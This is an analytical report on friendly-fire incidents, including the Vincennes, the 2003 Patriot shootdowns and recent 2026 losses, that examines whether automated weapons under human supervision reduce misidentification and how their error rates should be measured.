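The same analyst concluded that what appears on a screen can be deceptive. The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed more of the error to the operators. Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led operators to distort the data to fit the attack they expected, which the team called "scenario fulfillment". The display made their task harder because they had to compare successive altitude numbers to tell a climb from a descent, during a gun battle and with about seven minutes between the airliner's takeoff and the launch.

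One operator also reported a military IFF reply of a kind the crew associated with F-14s. The recordings contain no such reply from the airliner. Most likely, the operator's equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up a reply from a military aircraft there, which the operator then attributed to the airliner.

### A Ranger platoon, 2009

Ground combat produces far fewer recordings, so firsthand accounts matter more. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, the platoon had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from burning ammunition was drifting up the ridge.

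Intercepted enemy radio traffic indicated that fighters were tracking the platoon and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," Ramos writes. He authorized fire, and the platoon hit the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

The strength of three matching reports as evidence depends on how independent they are. Suppose each is wrong one time in ten. If they are independent, all three will be wrong only once in 1,000 cases. If the second and third observers look where the first one pointed and see what he described, the figure is closer to one in ten. Ramos does not explain how the reports came about, so we cannot tell whether his were independent. The radio intercepts could have been accurate and still contained no information about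 who was moving at that spot. On the Black Hawk mission, the leader clearly overcounted his evidence when he treated his wingman's reply as a second identification, because the reply contained no identification.

### The losses of 2026

On March 1, 2026, early in the US war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, but the incident is too poorly understood to be used as evidence about causes. Everyone aboard survived. The United States and Kuwait both acknowledged friendly fire but gave no details while they investigated. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) sets out two accounts. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired. The more common view at the time was that the fire came from a Kuwaiti Patriot missile battery, the type of system that shot down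 two allied aircraft in 2003.

Later coverage has not settled whether a fighter pilot or a Patriot battery fired. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) called it a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident, which fits either account. This matters for comparing people with machines, because the three losses resulted from a human decision if a pilot fired but may belong in the record of supervised automation if a Patriot battery did.

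The number of aircraft is a limited clue to the cause. If 2 percent of transponders fail, independently of one another, the chance that those in three particular jets all fail is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A shared cause is much more likely, such as wrong codes in all three jets, a fault in the shooter's receiver, or a shooter who never checked. The number of aircraft doesn't indicate whether the shooter was a person or an automated system.

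On December 4, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. Two days later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot was in good condition. *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (Aviation Week, 2026) describes the jet as shot down, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit it. Central Command did not identify the other aircraft or explain how it chose its target. It did say that Iran had just launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces nearby, which resembles the situation around the Gettysburg. A full investigation is under way.

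Including this loss, the United States appears to have lost four fighters to friendly fire in the war, according to Abraham's count in *Iran war* (2026). That is a high number for a force that rarely loses fighters.

### Would a machine have fired?

Software using the same data would probably not have fired at the Iranian airliner, but it probably would have fired at the Super Hornets. The cases of the Black Hawks and the Rangers are harder to judge, because the outcome would have depended on how well the software could recognize them by sight.

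The shooters in all four cases expected an enemy before they had identified one. A strong expectation can lead people to misread evidence that should correct it. In July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily mistook 144 American transport planes for enemy raiders. *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989) reports that when the gunners saw the parachutes of American paratroopers, they suspected that the planes were dropping mines and tried to shoot the mines in the air. The gunners destroyed 23 planes, and 229 paratroopers were killed, wounded or missing.

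Fear doesn't affect how a computer reads numbers. A program that compared the airliner's successive altitudes would have registered both the climb and the civilian code. This is the best argument in these cases for automating at least part of the decision. But people also build expectations into machines. Even with perfect altitude data, a program with the rule "treat any aircraft as hostile if it approaches from a military airfield and ignores warnings" might have fired on the airliner.

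The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A program designed to treat this as fact would give an unknown aircraft zero chance of being friendly, and no later evidence could raise that probability. To use invented numbers, suppose the program instead allowed a 5 percent chance that the report was wrong and the aircraft was a friendly jet, so the odds of friend to enemy were 1 to 19. If the aircraft's speed and path were 20 times as likely for a returning jet as for a missile, the odds would become 20 to 19, or about a 51 percent chance that it was friendly. That should be enough to justify holding fire for another look. A running count of jets launched and landed would be a simpler remedy and would need no AI.

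Time pressure only partly explains these errors. It was severe on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, but the F-15 pilots could have flown past again or asked the radar plane more questions, and they still misidentified their targets. A machine would have an advantage when there are too many checks to make in a few seconds, or when people are exhausted after 20 hours of fighting. But its speed could also make a mistake worse. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third jet but never fired at it, and public accounts do not explain why. An automatic system working through the same targets might have launched missiles at all three jets before anyone spoke up on the radio.

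A machine has the least advantage over people when equipment is broken. If other software holds up an IFF reply, a program lacks the same information as a human operator. It could do better only by accounting for how strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy. When IFF works and 98 percent of friendly aircraft reply, only 2 percent are silent. If enemies never reply, silence is 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If a fault loses half of all friendly replies, silence is only twice as likely from an enemy, which is weak evidence for shooting. The Gettysburg's new shift treated weak evidence as strong because nobody had told them about the fault. A machine could keep the fault log from one shift to the next, and might detect the fault itself when aircraft already identified as friendly stopped replying. Designers would have to build this in, because by default a program will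 treat its inputs as reliable, much as the new shift did.

Poor coordination causes some errors that a machine would repeat and others that it would avoid. In March 2003, an American A-10 attack plane fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah, Iraq. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), investigators blamed several factors, including bad communications links and a battle plan that changed during the fight, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. If the decision to fire was reasonable given that information, a machine with the same information would most likely have fired too.

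On February 17, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Apache helicopter destroyed two American armored vehicles after the battalion commander, who was flying as gunner, read the wrong grid coordinate on his navigation system. GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, found that the misreading made the vehicles appear to be north of the friendly line, where ground troops had reported an enemy. The ground commander authorized the attack on that basis. A weapon that took its coordinates directly from the navigation system would not have misread them.

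Ramos opposes letting a machine make the final decision, but he believes AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. That seems right if one feed contradicted the others, for example by showing the Rangers' own positions. The software would have had nothing to flag if the platoon's position reports were late or missing, as they often are in mountains.

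In these cases, the people who knew the aircraft were friendly mostly had that information in a form that a weapon's software may not accept. The radar plane's controllers had a label on a different screen. The woman on the carrier had a voice radio, as did whoever asked the Gettysburg to stop shooting. A fully autonomous air defense system would need to be able to receive such a warning from anyone in the force, decide whether it was genuine, and stop a missile already in flight.

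## Friendly fire by automated weapons under human supervision

The US Army's Patriot air defense system has automated much of the decision to fire since the 1980s. A battery consists of a radar, a control trailer where two soldiers watch computer displays, and truck-mounted missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied jets and killed three airmen, and an American pilot whose jet had been targeted by a Patriot radar fired on it. Soldiers were supposed to supervise the software, so these incidents are good evidence of how much protection a human supervisor provides.

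### How Patriot classifies and engages targets

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software tracks objects and recommends targets, but an operator must authorize any launch. In automatic mode, the software launches missiles unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken launch would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly planes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, took part in early studies that found Patriot's automatic rules too "brittle", meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it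 told crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

In both modes, the software classifies each track by comparing the object's speed, height and path with stored profiles and taking account of any IFF reply. It shows the resulting label as an icon on the operators' displays. In 2003 the rules for firing depended on this label. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. A battery could also defend itself against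 anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Crews therefore had little reason to fire at anything labeled as an aircraft, especially as no Iraqi aircraft were flying. The danger was that the software would label a friendly aircraft as a missile.

### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

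As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's profile for an anti-radiation missile. The profile was very broad because it covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought it should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's failure to answer the battery's IFF query also contributed to the hostile label.

The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. They launched in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the jet's path changed.

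Accounts differ on how long they had. The British board says about a minute, whereas Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than 10 seconds. Both had access to investigation records, but neither explains what moment they measured from. A minute might have been long enough to radio someone with a better picture of the airspace, but ten seconds would not.

Even calling headquarters would have been difficult, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach headquarters only by relaying radio messages through a neighboring battery. The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

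The battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF power supply had probably failed. Ground crew had checked the system before takeoff, but the cockpit had no warning for some power failures, and the board found no firm evidence that the jet responded to any IFF query during its mission. The crew did not know their IFF was broken, so they could not follow the procedures for returning without it.

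McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, observes that the battery relied on one source of identification, which failed. The analysis follows a school of safety engineering that separates the reliability of parts from the safety of the whole. In the Tornado case, Patriot's radar, software and missile all worked as designed, and they would have passed a test that checked only whether they met their specifications.

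### The American F-16

On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar, the Associated Press reported the next day, citing Central Command. Nobody was hurt. A defense official told AFP that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

Much less is known about the battery's side of this incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for launching a missile, but no public account establishes how the software had labeled the jet, what the crew saw or how long they had. StrategyPage's unsigned *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew left the battery in automatic mode while they sheltered from Iraqi mortar fire. If so, nobody was supervising the weapon. However, Robert Riggs,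 a television reporter with the unit, recalled that people there mistook the F-16's strike for mortar fire, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The story of the absent crew may have come from that confusion, and is too poorly supported to rely on.

In this case the pilot decided to fire, apparently because of a radar warning. The Air Force said that the pilot did not know the radar was American. The military newsletter Trench Art quotes another pilot's reaction, taken from Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Lambeth also describes pilots who maneuvered violently, released decoys and radioed for help to get a Patriot to break its lock. These false alarms harmed the force even when no missile was fired, but a count of wrongful launches would omit them.

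### The Navy F/A-18

On April 2, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The three main accounts agree that the software reported a missile where there was none and that nobody caught the mistake in time, but they disagree about nearly everything else.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the incident. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the center ordered two missiles launched. Central Command did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for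 a much faster missile.

According to Hawley, radar interference, not the jet, produced the false ballistic missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only for the batteries to prepare. But in automatic mode the software needed only a ready launcher to fire, and the first one available fired. The missile was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys a target by colliding with it. As it neared the predicted meeting point, it switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18 that happened to be there.

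The third account comes from CNA, the research organization that also studied friendly-fire casualties in Iraq. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports CNA's finding that the software recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

The accounts differ on whether people ordered the launch deliberately, caused it by accident, or approved it without checking, and each version calls for a different remedy. Better evidence might have stopped the launch that Central Command describes. If Hawley is right, the remedies are a display that shows plainly what "ready" will do and a less confusing safeguard than the one commanders had just added. Hawley's account is the most specific and explains how a missile aimed at a fast target could hit a slow jet, but the official summary is too short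 to confirm it or rule it out.

Public accounts of who was to blame are also inconsistent. Hawley says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command center for failing to abort the missile in flight, a recommendation he thought unfair. A Central Command spokesperson said that no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the same investigation found violations of standard launch procedures. A later review may have rejected the board's recommendation.

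Both batteries that reported the missile were Patriots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from radars of different designs. If interference can create a false track on one radar, it may do the same on another of the same design nearby. The two operators in a control trailer are not independent of each other either. An executive at Raytheon, the main contractor, told the Los Angeles Times that in a busy battle both soldiers have exactly the same display up and work together to confirm targets. The second operator can catch a slip by the first, but neither can tell from that display whether it is wrong.

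In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) reports that some Patriot crews had already seen false missile targets and wondered whether they were real. He asks whether chronic problems with the upgraded system contributed to White's death. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) acknowledges that Patriot units in different countries did not share information about such anomalies. Like the new shift on the Gettysburg, crews who had not been told about the fault could not allow for it.

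### What the inquiries blamed

The US and British findings on the Tornado differ mainly in breadth. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the jet's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also accepted that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, including the rules, the missile profile, the training and a flight route planned without accounting for where the Patriots were. The British explanation is more useful because transponders fail in every war, and a defense that kills a friendly aircrew whenever one fails is badly designed.

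The Defense Science Board looked at all three incidents and identified three shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF system performed "very poorly". Training exercises had shown this for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing that Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes likewise said that electronic identification had shown "low reliability".
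- Patriot batteries, warships and radar planes did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it met nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights.

The third finding is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. The same software and training might have been sensible in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly planes. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

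The Army Research Laboratory began its own study in 2004, after the general in charge of Army air defense asked why operators had shown such "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, who worked on the study, traced the problem to years before the war. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks. The Army and its contractors assumed that operators would catch these errors, but never tested whether they could. The Army also did not teach crews about this weakness. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and its drills rewarded them for performing routines smoothly. According to an Army information paper, crews also knew very little about the settings loaded into Patriot at the start of an operation or how those settings affected the air battle.

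The most serious of these failures was not testing whether the people in the trailer could spot the software's errors. Testers had already found that the software confused aircraft with missiles, so safety depended on the operators catching such mistakes. Yet the Army treated soldiers' performance as secondary and assumed later training could fix it.

### Why supervision failed

Hawley considers the supervisor's job nearly impossible to do well. The general who commissioned the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People cannot stay alert for hours while nothing unusual happens. They also check a system less the longer it works properly, and automation bias sets in.

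Operators also lose the ability to take over. As supervisors, they no longer identify aircraft by hand all day, so they fall out of practice and don't know what is in the sky. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what is happening. Hawley argues that operators therefore need more skill with automation, because to intervene properly they must know how the software reaches its results and where it tends to fail. After 1991 the Army instead shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the trailers.

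A more reliable machine can make this worse, because soldiers see fewer of its errors. Suppose that false missile tracks appear at random, on average once in every 1,000 hours of watch, and that a soldier spends 500 hours at the console before moving to another job. About 60 percent of soldiers would leave without ever seeing a false track. If engineers made false tracks ten times rarer, about 95 percent would never see one. Simulators can give soldiers some of this experience, but Hawley warns that they are least effective for the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most.

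Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American policy had long required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining it. He writes that, in practice, developers and users were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

This explanation deserves weight partly because Hawley gave it in advance. In a 1992 paper, he warned against relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. Research on aviation and nuclear power stations had found similar problems. *Patriot Wars* is openly a personal account by someone whose advice the Army had ignored, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently criticized the same training.

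Boredom explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado noticed the track and acted on it within a minute, so boredom was hardly the problem. A more alert crew would have seen the same symbol and the same missing IFF reply. The crew needed information from outside the system, or a rule that allowed them to wait.

Hawley and the Defense Science Board also differ on human control. The board responded to the shootdowns by recommending more of it. The laboratory's first recommendations were similar, but by 2017 Hawley had come to think that it was often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Giving operators more authority helps only if they have the time, skill and information to use it.

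### What changed afterward

The first changes were restrictions. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Trench Art reports that commanders also banned fully automatic operation and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF mode, which was more reliable. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by radio after takeoff and changing the Tornado so that its cockpit warning worked for every kind of failure.

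According to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the Army then gave Patriot command centers satellite radios and improved the software that classifies and matches tracks. It also tried a larger command post because it thought two people in a van were no longer enough. Instructors began using scenarios like those of 2003 and teaching operators how to question the software's labels.

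Friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of the new software and command post. Hawley's team had seen before the test that the crews' training was inadequate. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode and typically use automatic. The rule therefore does not protect aircraft that the software mistakes for one of these missiles. The software had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the track that led to White's death carried a ballistic missile label, so both would have qualified for automatic engagement under the manual.

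Public evidence on Patriot's more recent performance is thin. Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024. Patriot may also have been responsible for the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, but *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributes the loss only to "Kuwaiti air defenses", without naming the weapon or its operating mode. New Lines Magazine found the idea of a Patriot error puzzling because the Iranian ballistic missiles that the batteries were there to stop look nothing like an F-15 on sensors, but the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down earlier looked nothing like an Iraqi missile either.

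### Automatic guns

Accidents with automatic guns have more varied causes. The best known of these guns is the Phalanx, which is guided by radar and defends warships against missiles. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi missile flew toward the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked onto the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody was injured, and a British destroyer shot down the missile.

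The gun misidentified the chaff as a missile, not the Missouri as an enemy, and the battleship was in the line of fire. A program that recognized friendly ships perfectly could still have made this mistake if it did not also check what lay beyond the target.

In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack plane that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. The gun hit the plane instead of the target, but the main error was procedural. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the plane left the gun's engagement area.

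The deadliest of these accidents occurred in October 2007, when a South African Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun went out of control during an exercise and killed nine soldiers. South Africa's official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, although early press reports had suspected the gun's computer. The accident therefore probably involved no target identification.

A reliability standard that covered only misidentification would include the Missouri and arguably the A-6, but not the nine deaths. The Pentagon's vocabulary may encourage such a narrow standard. Toropin reports that its chief spokesman said on December 6, 2026, that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term fits a gun that locks onto chaff well enough, but it doesn't suit a gun that breaks down while firing.

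### What a human veto is worth

The value of a veto depends on how often the supervisor rejects the machine's mistakes. Suppose the software raises 100 false alarms. A supervisor who checks them against separate information and wrongly approves 10 percent would allow 10 bad launches. One who trusts the screen and approves 95 percent would allow 95, only five fewer than with no supervisor. Both arrangements have a "human in the loop", and testing the software alone would not show the difference between them.

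In the cases above, the human veto offered little protection. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only one source of identification. The officer at the command center could have aborted the missile that hit the F/A-18, but may not have realized that a launch order had in effect been given until the missile was in the air. A Phalanx burst lasts only seconds, which leaves little time to stop it, and a veto does not help when the gun is broken. On the Yugiri, the mistake was the human decision.

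But accident reports, like casualty tables, leave out the times when someone rightly held fire. Riggs's description of operators wondering whether targets were real suggests that they dismissed some, and because dozens of batteries were tracking tens of thousands of flights, operators may have done so often. The Patriot record therefore shows that a veto can fail badly, but not how many aircraft human supervisors saved.

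A veto would do more good if crews had permission to wait, but waiting is also risky. A real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the battery's radar and left the troops behind it exposed to ballistic missiles. But one did hit a Patriot radar near Najaf the next day, and nobody was hurt. Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA study, argues for accepting more risk to machines to identify targets properly. This is sensible when the radar stands apart from its crew and another battery can defend the same troops.

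The same trade is much harder to accept with ballistic missiles aimed at people. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries also did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

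After the 1991 war, the Army said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then reduced its claim to 24. The leader of a congressional study told the Los Angeles Times that the best evidence supported between zero and four. The 2003 results rest on better observation, although the Iraqi missiles were slower than Scuds and did not break up in flight. Even if Patriot missed one or two of them, the case for automation against such targets is strong. In 1991, a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from engaging a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers, more than nine times as many people as died in both Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

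Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where a supervisor who trusts the software too little could let some through. In April 2003, the Air Force began requiring its permission for every Patriot shot. Hawley thought the time limits made this unworkable against ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop, so nobody learned what harm the extra caution would have done.

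## Which mistakes to count and what to divide them by

In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fought 11 engagements and shot down friendly aircraft in two of them. That is a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent, which Hawley calls unacceptable. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, so Patriot units shot down one in every 20,500 flights. Both rates are correct, but the first is about 3,700 times the second because it divides the two mistakes by engagements instead of flights. A reliability bar therefore has to specify what the mistakes are divided by.

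### The four outcomes

When a weapon encounters an object, it either fires or holds fire, and the object is either a valid target or not. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | Weapon fires | Weapon holds fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object is an enemy | Correct fire | Missed threat |
| Object is not a valid target | False engagement | Correct restraint |

Suppose a weapon encounters 100 enemy vehicles and 1,000 friendly ones, and fires on 90 of the enemies and 10 of the friends. Testers could report several rates:

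- The detection rate is the proportion of enemies it fires on, here 90 percent. The other 10 percent is the miss rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the proportion of friendly objects it fires on, here 10 of 1,000, or 1 percent.
- The wrongful share is the proportion of its engagements that are false, here 10 of 100, or 10 percent.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless for judging a weapon. It is 98 percent in this example, but a Patriot force in Iraq that never fired would have scored 99.98 percent, by sparing 41,000 friendly flights and failing to engage nine missiles.

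If a person supervises the weapon, these rates should measure the combined performance of person and weapon. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modeled a weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets with some human involvement. They found that the person often contributes little to the outcome, even when formally given a major role. The operator's own error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the person and weapon together will hit friendly forces.

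### Counting mistakes and chances to make them

The number of mistakes depends on the counting rule. On March 25, 2003, near Basra, the crew of a British Challenger 2 tank mistook hot spots for enemy soldiers and fired a shell that landed near two other Challengers, injuring several crewmen. A few minutes later they mistook one of those tanks, which was reversing, for an enemy vehicle and fired again. The second shell hit the other tank and killed two soldiers. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defense analysts, treat this as one incident. For a reliability standard, it should count as two false engagements. The first shot should count even if it had hurt nobody, and the second should count separately because the crew had a new chance to identify the target before firing.

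The number of chances to make a mistake is harder to define. A radar might reassess the same jet every second. If each reassessment counts as a chance, a ten-minute flight past a battery provides 600 chances, and a developer could halve the error rate by having the software check twice as often. It makes more sense to count one chance per encounter, meaning an object's whole passage through the weapon's range.

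Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what its mistakes are divided by. About 60 batteries were in the field, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If there were 2 million, Patriot's error rate was one in a million. But most of those observations were probably easy, such as a jet cruising far from the battery and answering IFF correctly. Even the rate of one in 20,500 flights may make Patriot look more reliable than it was, since many flights may never have looked like a missile.

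Operating time is another possible denominator. If all 60 batteries ran around the clock for 30 days, they operated for a total of 43,200 hours and shot down one friendly aircraft per 21,600 hours. They probably ran for less time, which would make the hourly rate somewhat higher.

The friendly-fire rate for artillery also depends on the denominator, so a vendor and a critic could quote very different figures from the same data. *Introduction and Historical Perspective* reports a RAND study of simulated artillery fire at the Army's National Training Center. Between 3 and 4 percent of artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only a third of missions had any effect on troops, so friendly fire made up about a tenth of the effective ones. Of the 116 battles, 51, or 44 percent, included at least one mission that hit friendly forces.

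### When nearly everything in the sky is friendly

The wrongful share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of enemies among all the objects a weapon encounters. Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the strength of the evidence, gives the probability that a target is friendly once the weapon has fired on it:

P(friend | fires) = (F × a) ÷ (F × a + E × d)

F and E are the numbers of friends and enemies the weapon encounters, a is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate.

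The Defense Science Board described the Iraqi airspace as having about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose a weapon there fires on 99 percent of enemy missiles and 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft. For every 4,000 friendly flights and one enemy missile, it would fire on average at 4 friendly aircraft and 0.99 missiles. About 80 percent of its engagements would be against friendly aircraft.

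To reduce that share to 1 percent with the same detection rate, the weapon could fire on only 0.01 friends for every 0.99 enemies. With 4,000 friends, that means a false-alarm rate of one in 400,000. Patriot's rate of one in 20,500 flights was about 20 times that.

Army Technology, a trade publication, suggests that commercial manufacturing's "Six Sigma" goal of fewer than four errors per million may be impossible in war. For 99 percent of its shots to be right, a weapon in the 2003 airspace would have to come close to that goal, with an error rate of one in 400,000, or 2.5 per million. An error rate of 2.5 percent, the publication notes, would mean 250 potential friendly-fire incidents in 10,000 missions. Applied to every flight in Iraq, that rate would have meant about 1,000 potential incidents.

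Besides improving its software, a force can improve these odds by reducing the number of friends the weapon has to judge. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, routes where batteries expect friendly aircraft. If such measures removed 99 percent of friendly flights from those the weapon has to judge, the ratio would fall from 4,000 friends per enemy to 40, and a false-alarm rate of one in 4,000 would be enough. This assumes that the remaining flights are no harder to identify than those removed and that the enemy does not learn to use the corridors.

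The wrongful share also depends on the enemy's behavior. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of 9, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, its wrongful share would have been 0.2 percent instead of 18, even though it would have been no better at recognizing a friendly jet. A contract or policy that sets a maximum wrongful share therefore doesn't set a definite standard unless it also specifies the base rate.

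### The trade-off with missed threats

The simplest way to reduce false engagements is to require more evidence before firing, but this also lets more enemies through. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to automatic safety systems, contrasts two cases of this trade-off. An elevator door should almost never fail to detect a person in its way, even if it sometimes reopens for nothing. A system that takes over a jet to stop it from hitting the ground should rarely do so needlessly, because needless takeovers interrupt the mission and make pilots stop trusting the system. With a weapon, both kinds of error can kill friendly troops, either by firing on them or by letting through an enemy who attacks them.

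Signal detection theory describes the choice mathematically. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) sets out the basic version, in which a system reduces its evidence to one measurement and compares it with a threshold. Enemies tend to score higher than friends, but the two groups overlap, so raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

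The weapon described earlier detects 99 percent of enemies and fires on 0.1 percent of friends. If its scores for friends and enemies follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until it fired on one friend in 400,000 would make it miss about 20 percent of enemies. At its original threshold, the weapon would have shot down about 41 friendly aircraft over the 41,000 flights and nine missiles of 2003, and missed almost no missiles. At the stricter threshold, it would most likely have shot down no friendly aircraft and missed about two missiles.

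The stricter setting looks better in that example, but missed threats can be deadly, as the Scud strike at Dhahran showed. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, mentions an allegation that an Iraqi fighter escaped because identification rules in the Gulf War were too strict, and that it later shot down an American jet. The Pentagon was uncertain but believed a surface-to-air missile had shot down the jet.

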